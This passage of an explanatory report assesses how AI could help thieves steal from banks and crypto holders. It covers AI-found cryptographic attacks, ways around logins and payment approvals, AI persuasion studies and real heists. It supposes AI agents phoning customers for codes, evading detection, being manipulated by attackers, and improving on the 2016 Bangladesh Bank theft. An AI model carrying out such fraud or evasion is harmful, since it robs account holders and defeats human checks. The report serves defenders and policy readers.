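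*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 tasks, mostly schemes that had lost in competitions to become US standards. To pass, a model's attack program had to beat another program that held the secret key, so a plausible but mistaken argument wasn't enough. The models broke 32 to 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and 6 to 12 of the 142 for which the team had found no published practical attack. Two models independently discovered how to recover the full 128-bit key of a scheme called SpoC. Some other successes relied on weak code that resulted from gaps in a scheme's specification.

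Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on that test, also gave Mythos Preview harder targets. One was HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which had survived two years of expert review. Mythos found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US competition the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

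Google DeepMind's agents found a faster way to forge RSA signatures made with 1,024-bit keys, a size already retired as too short. The Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) says the method works only if the attacker controls about half or more of the data being signed, and that it doesn't threaten the longer keys banks use.

| Target | Best attack before | Attack found by AI | Why systems in use were safe |
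|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, smallest key size | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps | Nobody had deployed it |
| AES cipher, 7 of its 10 rounds | Far too slow to run | 200–800 times faster, still far too slow | The real cipher has 10 rounds |
| LEA cipher, 13 of its 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ steps | Under an hour on a desktop computer | The real cipher has 24 rounds |
| RSA signatures, 1,024-bit keys | Not practical | 1,600 times faster | Current keys have at least 2,048 bits |

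AES, the cipher that protects most encrypted internet traffic, scrambles data in repeated rounds. Researchers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the safety margin. Fluri and colleagues put the best known attacks at about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. Because the difficulty rises so steeply, breaking seven rounds a few hundred times faster leaves the full cipher about as safe as before. The earlier attack that Mythos improved also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

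Mythos found the AES attack almost entirely autonomously, but in early runs it stopped trying because AES was so well studied, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result. A thief wouldn't need to check a proof, because he could try the stolen key. He could also test a new method on a curve with very short keys, where he'd see at once whether it worked.

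### Weaknesses that nobody has published

The most worrying evidence is secret. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies didn't name the systems and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics, not in anyone's code, and that they would not publish the methods.

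Both companies recommend that everyone move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods replace RSA and elliptic curves but not ciphers such as AES, so the weaknesses they found are probably in RSA, elliptic curves or something closely related.

Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that any system using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, without saying what he knew. Bitcoin fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to $50,900, according to Torpey's *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (2026). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's advice more narrowly, as a reason to abandon certain 256-bit curves sooner, especially P-256 and Curve25519. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* stresses that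 this was his interpretation of indirect wording. The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

Bitcoin and Ethereum use a different 256-bit curve, secp256k1. An attack on P-256 might also work on secp256k1, or it might depend on a feature that secp256k1 lacks.

A weakness in the encryption may also not be enough to make theft practical. If the secret method made the search for a 256-bit key a million times faster, the search would still take about 11,000 years by the earlier calculation. AI companies can also benefit from seeming powerful, and Metz reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15% while rumours of a breakthrough were spreading. But OpenAI and Anthropic are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned, which suggests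 they don't expect the weakness to stay harmless.

Failed attacks would be informative too. If a lab had spent millions of dollars trying to break Bitcoin's elliptic curve and failed, owners would have good reason to feel safer. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, has asked the labs to publish their unsuccessful attempts for this reason.

AI's recent successes in pure mathematics are weaker evidence. Metz reports that an unreleased OpenAI system solved a million-dollar problem in September, and Anthropic says that one of its models resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Neither result provides a faster way to find keys. A proof often confirms what mathematicians already believed, and attackers could already have designed methods that assumed it was true. But finding a new attack on elliptic curves would take the same ability as these results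 did, to come up with ideas that experts have missed. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, thinks "it would be a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived.

### Quantum computers

The threat from quantum computers is separate from the threat from AI, although the news coverage often combined them. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography on a large enough quantum computer. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but the method requires no AI or further mathematical discovery.

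In April 2026, researchers from Google, the Ethereum Foundation and two universities published a much lower estimate of what it would take to attack a 256-bit curve, according to ShiftArray's *Quantum Computing May Be Closer to Breaking Modern Cryptography Than Previously Thought* (2026). The attack still isn't practical. The Standard reports that the industry doesn't expect widespread use of quantum computers before 2035, though Aaronson says that some people expect a suitable machine within a few years. An attacker would need only one such machine, so the threat could arrive before quantum computers are widespread.

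AI can also help design methods for quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published a method, found by its models, for attacking the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is faster than older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the method would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, which would take far more atoms than the observable universe contains. Anthropic nevertheless said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics both standards use.

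Banks can prepare for a break more easily than blockchains can, because a bank controls its own systems and can replace the cryptography in them. The replacement is slow, though. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US government agencies have until the end of 2030 to start using post-quantum methods for key agreement on their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 for signatures. The web has moved faster on encryption. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* quotes Cloudflare as saying that post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human traffic reaching its network.

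On a blockchain, the community has to agree on a new kind of signature, and then every owner has to move her own coins to an address that uses it. Nobody can do this for an owner who has lost her key. Coin Insider reports that the security firm Fireblocks has released a quantum-resistant format for Bitcoin transactions, but only as unaudited research code. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake says Bitcoin and Ethereum plan to use signatures based on hash functions, which make digital fingerprints of data. He says Anthropic's result vindicates this cautious choice. Hash-based signatures don't depend on the mathematics Anthropic attacked, but they are much larger, so fewer transactions would fit in each block.

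Spies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, the NSA warns in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. This puts banks' old customer data at risk. Blockchains have a similar problem because public keys stay on the ledger forever, and a future attacker could use one to take any coins it still controls. Many Bitcoin addresses hide the public key until the owner first spends from them, which gives untouched coins some protection.

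Breaking the encryption, whether with AI or a quantum computer, would also have different consequences for banks and crypto assets. An attacker who could impersonate a bank's website or read its traffic would still have to get past the bank's other defenses, while one who had the private key to a crypto wallet could sign a transfer immediately.

### Mistakes in the code

Mathematically sound encryption can still fail if a programmer implements it badly. A private key is hard to guess only if the software picked it at random. If the software derived the key from the time of day, for example, a thief would only have to try the possible times.

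AI has already traced numbers back to a poor number generator. In October, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had worked out how the NSA chose the published starting numbers behind several standard curves, including P-256. The question had been open for 25 years, and the model answered it in under half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that the numbers came from lrand48, a simple generator that the NSA had started with the computer's clock. The model reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to find the clock times used.

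This did not weaken the curves, because their starting numbers were never secret. A wallet that made private keys in the same way would be insecure, because the usual command for starting lrand48 accepts only 2³² values, or about 4.3 billion, and an ordinary computer could try them all within a day.

Signing needs fresh random numbers too. Bitcoin's original signature scheme combines the private key with a secret number that the wallet should use for only one signature. One signature gives an observer one equation with two unknowns, the private key and the secret number. If the wallet reuses the secret number, the observer has two equations with the same two unknowns and can solve for the private key.

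In 2013, a fault in Android's random number generator led some Bitcoin wallets to repeat numbers meant to be used only once, and thieves took about 55 bitcoins, then worth roughly $6,000. That August, bitcoin.org told owners of affected wallets to update the software and move their coins to new addresses. Updating alone wasn't enough, because keys the faulty generator had already made stayed weak after the update.

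Many programs share the same cryptographic library, a collection of ready-made code, so one bug can expose all of them. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL library that became public in 2014. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which sometimes included its private key.

Anthropic says Mythos has found errors of this general kind in several major cryptographic libraries, and that some of the errors would let an attacker break the encryption. Anthropic doesn't name the libraries in its post. Coin Insider reports that an AI scan also found a flaw in Bitcoin Core, the main software for Bitcoin's nodes. The flaw could crash a node but didn't expose keys, and developers released a fix before making the flaw public in October.

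Bugs like these are a much more promising target than the mathematics for a criminal with an AI agent. The criminal needs only one badly written wallet program, and the agent can search wallet code for bugs as it would any other software.

### Keys and data in use

Encryption protects data while a computer stores or sends it, but the computer normally has to decrypt the data to use it. A bank's payment software has to read the payee's account number and the amount, and a hot wallet has to use its private key to sign each transaction. An intruder who controls the machine at that moment can read the same data without breaking any encryption. A thief with a stolen login doesn't need to break it either, because the bank's systems treat the thief as the customer.

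Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an area that runs a program and aims to hide its data from the rest of the machine. Allen and colleagues say that this protection comes with "important provisos". Researchers have also trained neural networks to work out keys from tiny changes in a chip's power use, though this generally requires access to the device. Even a perfectly sealed chip would only prevent an intruder from copying the key. An intruder who controls the program that sends transactions to the chip could still send one that pays him, and the chip would sign it.

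## Getting past logins and human approval

A thief who can't break the encryption or copy a key can still pose as the account's owner or get the owner to approve the theft. Login checks guard against impersonation, and checks on individual payments guard against thefts the owner is led to approve. AI greatly helps a thief get past some of these checks but barely helps with others.

### What defeats each kind of login

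Passwords are the weakest login method because people pick ones that are easy to guess, reuse them, and type them into fake websites. In March 2023, 1,598 accounts at Alliance Bank, part of Australia's Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, had the same password, 123456, which can be guessed without AI. Intruders got into about 257 accounts, according to Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026). The bank couldn't recover A$140,110 of the roughly A$490,000 involved, and in November 2026 it was fined A$8 million.

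A one-time code, sent by text message or shown in an app, stops a thief who has only the password. But a thief can still trick the customer into giving it away. A fake website can collect the code and pass it to the real bank before it expires, or a caller can claim to work for the bank and ask the customer to read it out. Fake websites have long done this automatically, but each phone call used to take up a criminal's time. AI agents could hold thousands of these calls at once.

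Voice and face checks compare the customer with a stored recording or picture, but a customer's voice and face aren't secret, and AI can now copy both. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and partially sighted people, describes a participant who had heard AI copies of voices and couldn't tell them from real ones. Another participant's family agreed on code words after scammers made fake emergency calls to older people she knew. An interview study can't measure how often these scams work. But the interviews suggest that banks that want to drop voice checks can't simply replace them with camera checks, because some blind customers can't easily use a camera check.

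Unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint is safer than sending a video to the bank, because a thief would also need the phone.

A passkey is a private key that a phone, computer or hardware token creates for one website. At login, the website sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the website's address. A scammer who persuades a customer that a fake site is her bank still can't get in, because her browser won't use the bank's passkey on a site with even a slightly different address, and she has no code to read out over the phone.

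| Login method | What a thief needs | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A good guess, a leaked copy or a fake website | Better guesses and more convincing fakes |
| One-time code | The code before it expires, or control of the customer's phone number | Many live conversations at once |
| Remote voice or face check | A good imitation | Cheap imitations |
| Passkey or hardware token | The unlocked device, or a way around the login | Help in finding software flaws, but no way to talk the customer out of her key |

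The middle two rows could arguably swap places, because copying a voice from a public video may now be easier than getting a code.

### Ways around a strong login

A thief can wait until the customer has logged in. Her bank's website then gives her browser a session token, a long random string that saves her from logging in again for every page. If malware on her computer copies the token, the thief may be able to continue her session from his own computer, however strong the login was. Banks can limit the damage by ending sessions quickly, tying each one to a device, and checking the customer's identity again before a payment.

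An attacker can also pose as a customer who has lost her phone. Every bank needs a way to let a customer back in after she loses the device that holds her passkey. If the bank accepts her date of birth and a link sent to her email address, her account is only as secure as her email, and the passkey adds very little protection.

Help desks are a similar problem, because their staff can override the normal checks and want to help. In 2025 Clorox, the American bleach maker, sued the IT company Cognizant over a 2023 hack. It claimed that Cognizant's help desk had given a caller passwords and reset an employee's second factor without checking who was calling. Cognizant replied that it had provided only a narrow help-desk service and didn't manage Clorox's security.

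Stolen personal data makes these calls easier. A cyberattack on the French bank BRED on 1 December 2026 exposed customers' personal details and account numbers. According to Khaleej Times, Hong Kong's regulators had already warned that criminals could use such data to impersonate customers and request payments. A data theft like the ones at the South Korean banks may therefore be a first step towards stealing money later.

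### Guessing a code a million times

Suppose a bank uses six-digit codes and locks an account after five wrong guesses. There are a million possible codes, so an attacker's chance of getting into any one account is:

5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0005%

An attacker who can try a million accounts should expect five successes, and his chance of at least one is about 99.3%. The lock doesn't prevent this, because it counts wrong guesses on each account separately.

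If the bank also counts wrong codes across all its accounts, and stops accepting logins from suspicious sources after 10,000 wrong codes, the attacker can try only 2,000 accounts. His expected number of successes falls from 5 to 0.01.

The attacker could try to hide by going slowly. Attacking a million accounts in a year would produce about 13,700 wrong codes a day. If ordinary customers mistype 4,000 codes a day, the total would more than quadruple, and the bank would surely notice. To raise the normal number by only 10%, he would have to spread the attack over 34 years. He would do better to divide it among 1,000 banks. Each would get only about 5,000 wrong codes in total, so banks need to share what they observe to detect this kind of attack.

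The attack in the example would be harder at most banks, because they ask for a code only after the correct password, so the attacker would first need a million passwords. But if the bank sends a new code on request and resets the guess count each time, the attack becomes easier. An attacker who requests 100 codes per account gets 500 guesses per account, and should expect 500 successes from a million accounts.

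AI can't improve the guesses, because the codes are random. It could help an attacker space them out and make the traffic look normal, but evasion was the skill at which GPT-6 Astra hardly improved in Irregular's tests. An attacker would do much better to use AI to ask people for their codes. If one customer in 1,000 would read a code to a plausible caller, a million calls would give the attacker access to 1,000 accounts, 200 times as many as guessing would.

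### Checks on the payment itself

Even when the right customer has logged in, someone may have manipulated her payment instruction, as Foundation.Ventures founder Michael Harding pointed out to Khaleej Times.

Since 2019, European Union rules have required *dynamic linking* for most online payments. The bank shows the customer the amount and payee, and her approval produces a code that works only for that amount and payee. If she approves a €50 payment to a builder and malware in her browser changes it to €5,000 for a thief, the code won't match and the bank will reject the payment.

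Dynamic linking doesn't help if the thief deceives the customer. He might pose as her builder and email her his own account number as the builder's new bank details. She would see the amount and account number she expected and approve the payment, and the code would tie it to the thief's account. Dynamic linking can also fail if malware controls the phone on which she checks the payment, because the screen could show €50 for the builder while she approved €5,000 for the thief.

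Companies often require a second employee to approve large payments. If each approver independently misses one forged invoice in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they look at the same forged invoice and the same altered supplier record, the second approver will probably miss whatever the first one missed, and the failure rate will be close to one in ten.

In a call-back check, an employee who receives a payment request phones the person who supposedly made it, using a number the company already has. A cloned voice doesn't help the thief, because the real person answers. The check fails if the employee dials a number given in the request, or if the thief has already changed the number on file. Rayad Kamal Ayub, who runs a Dubai firm called The Rayad Group, says that trusting the person on the phone must not count as permission to move money.

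A video call can be just as misleading. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) after a call with AI-generated copies of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the original message until the call. Phoning the real chief financial officer would probably have exposed the fraud.

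Crypto owners can keep their private key on a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen. Malware on the owner's computer can't change what that screen displays. For a simple payment, the device shows the recipient and the amount. For a complicated smart contract transaction, it may show only a long string of characters that few people can interpret. The owner then has to trust the description on the computer, which the device was meant to make unnecessary. Signers at the exchange Bybit mistakenly trusted such a description in 2025.

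Some crypto owners are starting to hand over these decisions to AI agents. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such agents, describes experimental ones that plan and make their own trades to pursue a goal such as a higher return. These agents may need access to the owner's private key. Software can refuse trades that look risky, but an attacker who manipulates the agent may no longer have to fool a person.

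### Can AI talk people into it?

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI model. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants didn't know whether their partner was human.

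| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had no AI model of their own, but they chose the topics, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

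The AI beat the coached debaters mainly by saying more. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced the AI to write short messages at human speed, its lead disappeared.

An AI scammer posing as a colleague would also have to type at human speed, because sending 300 words in a second would give it away. But at human speed the AI was still about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person, and participants rated it as more human-like than the fast version. A gang could run thousands of copies of the AI, but would find it very hard to hire thousands of elite debaters.

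The participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The number of wrong claims a partner made was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a chat about something else, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. This is the closest the study came to testing theft, but it is much easier to persuade someone to give an extra 21 pence to a famous charity than to send their savings to a stranger. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and the study didn't test voice or video.

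Knowing a lot about a victim may not make AI's arguments much more convincing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites conflicting earlier studies: one found that messages tailored to a person's psychology worked significantly better, while another found only small effects. Stolen data probably helps a scammer more by making his claimed identity believable.

Losses to real fraud are large, but AI's share of them is uncertain. The FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related crime separately for the first time in its report on 2025. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the $20.877 billion lost to all cybercrime. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The mix of scams may be different, so this doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can take.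 Investment scams, which tend to involve large losses, accounted for $632 million of the $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

The FBI thinks its figures for AI-enabled scams may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they know or suspect that the scammer used it, and a good voice clone gives them no reason to suspect it. But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't prove that the scam would have failed without it. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social media profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents among the uses the FBI described. A human criminal could be using AI as a tool in all of these, so the figures are weak evidence about autonomous systems.

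Deception accounts for most of the money lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts losses to online fraud at $17.7 billion, about 85% of the total. Call-backs and second approvers are meant to stop scams in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks a company to pay. These scams took $3 billion, according to ASIS International.

### When 100 signers weren't enough

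Multi-party signing should make deception much harder, because a thief would have to fool or rob many people at once. Chainflip, a service for exchanging assets between blockchains, used an unusually demanding version. Up to 150 validators each held one share of the key to its vaults, and 100 of them had to take part in every signature. They also replaced the key every three days, according to The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026).

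On 21 November 2026 a thief took about $12.6 million from the vaults with valid signatures that the validators had never made together.

Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, a blog post that relays the company's own report, explains how the theft happened. The day before, someone had registered as a candidate validator by putting up the minimum stake, worth roughly $10,000 at the pre-theft price. The network never admitted the candidate to the group that signs, but candidates could connect to the existing validators' computers. Chainflip hasn't confirmed every step, but it says the attacker used this connection to exploit a flaw in third-party networking software, ran his own code on the validators' computers, and copied their key shares. Once he had enough shares, he could sign by himself.

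The protection from requiring 100 of 150 validators to sign depends on how independent the validators are. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of breaking into each validator's computer. If the break-ins are independent, his chance of getting at least 100 is about 1 in 10⁶². If the computers all run the same flawed software, one exploit may work on all of them, which would raise his chance to 10%. Requiring 140 signatures instead of 100 would then make little difference.

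Human and automatic monitoring also failed. The bitcoin left at 6:41 a.m. UTC, and an automatic monitor posted a warning eight minutes later. The monitor didn't alert anyone directly because Chainflip was still testing it and it had a history of false alarms. The thief emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after the warning, and no team member raised the alarm until 7:41. A quick response to the warning might have saved the $4.86 million in that vault.

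The validators had replaced the key by 8:21, but the old one still controlled about $600,000 worth of bitcoin. The thief took that too, three hours later.

Chainflip numbers its withdrawals in sequence, and by then the numbers had reached about 315,000. The thief's withdrawal from the Ethereum vault had a 39-digit number. The analytics firm Bitquery found that of 299,677 signatures since 2023, only this one broke the sequence. The vault could have rejected any number out of order, but a thief with the key could presumably then have used the right number.

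Six months earlier, a different weakness had defeated shared signing at THORChain, a similar service. One malicious participant secretly reconstructed the whole key to one of its six vaults and took about $10 million. THORChain says its automatic halts didn't help because the thief already had the key and moved everything in one transaction. Over two and a half days, the participant had caused far more than its share of failed signing attempts. Each failure looked normal by itself, as five wrong codes on one bank account would, and nobody was counting them by participant.

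THORChain's security team later tried to reproduce the attack with the most advanced AI models available. The team already had the compromised key shares and knew where to look, but the work still took two cryptographers working around the clock with the models. This is decent evidence that AI couldn't easily have carried out this attack alone in mid-2026, though THORChain has some incentive to describe the attack as difficult. Blockworks points out that researchers had already published the underlying type of attack, and that fixes had existed for nearly three years. THORChain replies that nobody had previously combined the three flaws the thief used.

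AI can find mistakes in this kind of software. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes seven confirmed bugs that their AI tool found in an experimental cryptographic library from Cloudflare. One critical bug was in code for sharing a key among several parties. Chaliasos and Pham work for zkSecurity, which is developing the tool as a product, but the bugs were confirmed and Cloudflare has fixed them all.

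### Technical limits and human attention

Some of these barriers work even if the thief has completely convinced everyone he talks to. A passkey won't work on his fake website, a daily payment limit still caps what he can take, and a code linked to one payment (dynamic linking) can't authorise another. A more persuasive AI doesn't weaken these technical limits. But second approvers, call-backs and hardware screens help only if someone notices that something is wrong. The same is true of dynamic linking when the customer herself has the wrong account number.

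Technical limits are vulnerable too, because they depend on software. Chainflip's 100-signer rule, for example, failed without the thief having to persuade anyone. AI that is good at finding software flaws therefore threatens technical limits, just as persuasive AI threatens human approval. A simple rule such as a payment limit is probably the safest barrier, because it needs little code and no judgement, provided that neither a help desk nor the customer can raise the limit on the spot.

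Security staff also have limited attention. Chainflip's staff had good reason to distrust a monitor that kept raising false alarms. In March 2026, six weeks before the theft, THORChain suspended its rewards for reporting bugs because low-quality AI-generated reports were taking up too much of its security team's time. An attacker could deliberately overload a bank's staff in the same way, by using AI to send thousands of plausible false reports during a theft.

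A bank can give a customer more time to notice a scam by holding a large payment to a new payee for 24 hours. The thief then has to keep her fooled for a day instead of ten minutes. But an AI agent can cheaply keep talking to her all day, so the delay helps mainly if she mentions the payment to someone else.

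## Why stolen crypto is harder to recover than a bank transfer

Stolen crypto is harder to recover than a bank transfer mainly because the thief can send it to an address that only he controls. Money stolen from a bank account usually arrives in an account at another bank, which can still freeze it or send it back. This difference matters less if the thief can quickly convert the stolen money into crypto.

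### After a payment leaves the bank

A payment limit slows a thief down even when it doesn't stop him. If a bank caps payments from an account at $10 million a day, stealing $100 million takes ten days, which gives the bank time to notice.

A bank can discover a theft through *reconciliation*, the routine comparison of two records of the same payments. For example, a bank that keeps money at another bank checks the statements for that account against the payments it meant to make, which can reveal a payment it never ordered.

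The bank can then send a *recall*, which asks the receiving bank to return the money in a new payment. The receiving bank may refuse to return it without its customer's consent or a court order, but it can often freeze the account in the meantime. Even after settlement is final, the thief has no right to keep the money, and a court can order him to repay it.

Victims need to know whom to sue, though, and police need to know whom to arrest. Banks' identity checks are meant to provide a name, but they fail if the thief has used forged documents or borrowed someone else's account. Recalls also fail if the thief has already moved the money to somewhere that won't cooperate.

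### Bangladesh Bank, order by order

In February 2016, hackers tried to steal $951 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The US Department of Justice attributes the theft to a group backed by the North Korean government. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), from a lawsuit against the Philippine bank that received most of the stolen money, gives times and amounts for almost every step. Its claims about who knew what are one side's allegations.

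The hackers got in by sending emails in which they posed as job applicants. By March 2015 they had a hidden way into the network, which they studied for most of a year. In late January 2016 they reached the computers that sent payment instructions through Swift.

The hackers started sending orders at 8:55 p.m. Dhaka time (9:55 a.m. in New York) on Thursday 4 February, after staff in Dhaka had gone home for the Friday and Saturday weekend. They sent 36 orders in about an hour and a half. The New York Fed rejected 35 of them because they didn't name the intermediary bank that would pass the money on. The hackers added the missing details and resent 34, apparently forgetting one.

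| Payment order | Amount | Outcome (New York time) |
|---|---|---|
| To the "Shalika Fundation", Sri Lanka | $20 million | Paid, then returned |
| To "Cruz", Philippines | $6 million | Paid at 12:26 p.m. |
| To "Lagrosas", Philippines | $30 million | Paid at 12:59 p.m. |
| To "Vergara", Philippines | $20 million | Paid at 1:00 p.m. |
| To "Vasquez", Philippines | $25 million | Paid at 1:02 p.m. |
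| 30 other orders | $850 million | Blocked by the New York Fed |
| One order the hackers didn't resend | Unknown | Rejected for missing details |

The Daily Star's *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, a Reuters investigation, counts 35 orders instead of 36 and reports that the hackers re-sent all of them. But the $101 million the Fed paid and the $850 million it blocked, a figure Fortune (2016) also gives, add up to the $951 million in the American indictment.

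Most of the $850 million was saved by luck. The thieves' accounts were at a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. According to Reuters, that match prompted Fed staff to look more closely at the orders.

The orders should have looked strange anyway. Over the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 payment orders, fewer than two per working day and none to an individual. Now it seemed to be sending dozens in a few hours, mostly to individuals. But the Fed usually checked for unusual payments the day after receiving them. An official quoted in The Daily Star's *Before BB heist, Fed feared cyber attacks* said the automatic scanners worked well against money laundering and sanctions breaches but wouldn't stop a fraudulent transfer.

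At the end of Thursday the Fed's staff asked Bangladesh Bank about 12 of the orders. It was nearly 4 a.m. on a weekend in Dhaka, and the hackers had sabotaged the bank's systems so that messages didn't get through. They had also disabled the printer that normally recorded each payment, which made it harder for the bank to discover the theft through reconciliation.

The $20 million sent to Sri Lanka came back because of a spelling mistake. The Sri Lankan bank and an intermediary, Deutsche Bank, both queried the word "fundation", according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, and the Sri Lankan bank returned the money.

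The other $81 million reached four accounts at the Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines on Friday. Accomplices had opened the accounts the previous May with forged driving licences and deposits of $500 each. About $22.7 million left one of the accounts that afternoon. RCBC's staff became suspicious and put a hold on the accounts around 7 p.m., but managers lifted it within about 45 minutes.

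On Monday, a holiday in the Philippines, Bangladesh Bank sent RCBC recall requests, but RCBC had logged off Swift and nobody read them until 9:11 on Tuesday morning. Between 10:24 and 11:37, another $58.2 million left the accounts. When RCBC froze the accounts at 3:31 p.m., they held $68,335.63.

Much of the money went to casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law didn't cover at the time. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* reports that by January 2026 Bangladesh had recovered the $20 million from Sri Lanka, about $68,000 through RCBC, and roughly $14 million by other means. That leaves about $67 million missing, or 7% of what the thieves tried to take.

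Bangladesh can still pursue a bank for the stolen money. The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025) reports that a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from the Philippine bank RCBC in September 2025. The court may struggle to make RCBC pay, but it would have had no bank to pursue if the money had gone straight to an anonymous wallet.

An AI agent would probably have avoided the hackers' most basic mistakes. It could easily have corrected the spelling, filled in the missing bank details and checked the payees' addresses against public sanctions lists. Against the controls in place in 2016, it might have stolen much more of the $951 million. But it would still have needed accounts to receive the money and people to turn it into cash. The thieves had begun preparing the accounts almost nine months in advance and, if the complaint is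 right, had help from RCBC's staff.

### Crédit Mutuel Arkéa

Bank thieves in 2026 may not need casinos to launder the money they steal. On 4 November, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa (2026), a French cooperative banking group with assets of €211.5 billion, announced that a cyberattack had led to fraudulent transactions. It suspended some payments while it checked its systems, which delayed some customers' transfers.

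In a second statement that day, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa said the attackers had got in through a service provider's platform. They sent money from the bank's own account, not customers' accounts, to other banks, and may then have converted it into cryptocurrency. The bank denied that human error was the cause, and neither statement mentions AI. The bank wouldn't confirm press reports of a €118 million ($133 million) loss, but accepted that the figure was of the right order of magnitude. It had blocked part of the money and was trying to recover more.

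The bank could afford the loss. The reported €118 million is less than 0.06% of its assets and about half of its profit for the first six months of 2026, which Journal de l'économie's *Plus de 100 millions d'euros disparus* (2026) gives as €230 million. The bank said that customers' money was unaffected.

How the thieves got the money out is less certain. Linternaute's *Cyberattaque au Crédit Mutuel* (2026) quotes the journalist Grégory Raymond, who says that accomplices opened accounts at crypto exchanges with forged identities that passed the exchanges' checks. He says each payment from the bank named the supposed owner of the exchange account, so a check that the names matched would have found nothing wrong. Arkéa denies his claim that the attack came through Fortuneo, the group's online bank, and the rest of his account is also unconfirmed.

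KultureGeek's *Piratage de Fortuneo/Crédit Mutuel Arkéa* (2026) reports that the thieves withdrew most of the money as stablecoins and exchanged some of it for ether, Ethereum's currency. Some of the money ended up in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be very hard to trace. The exchange Crypto.com blocked some of the funds.

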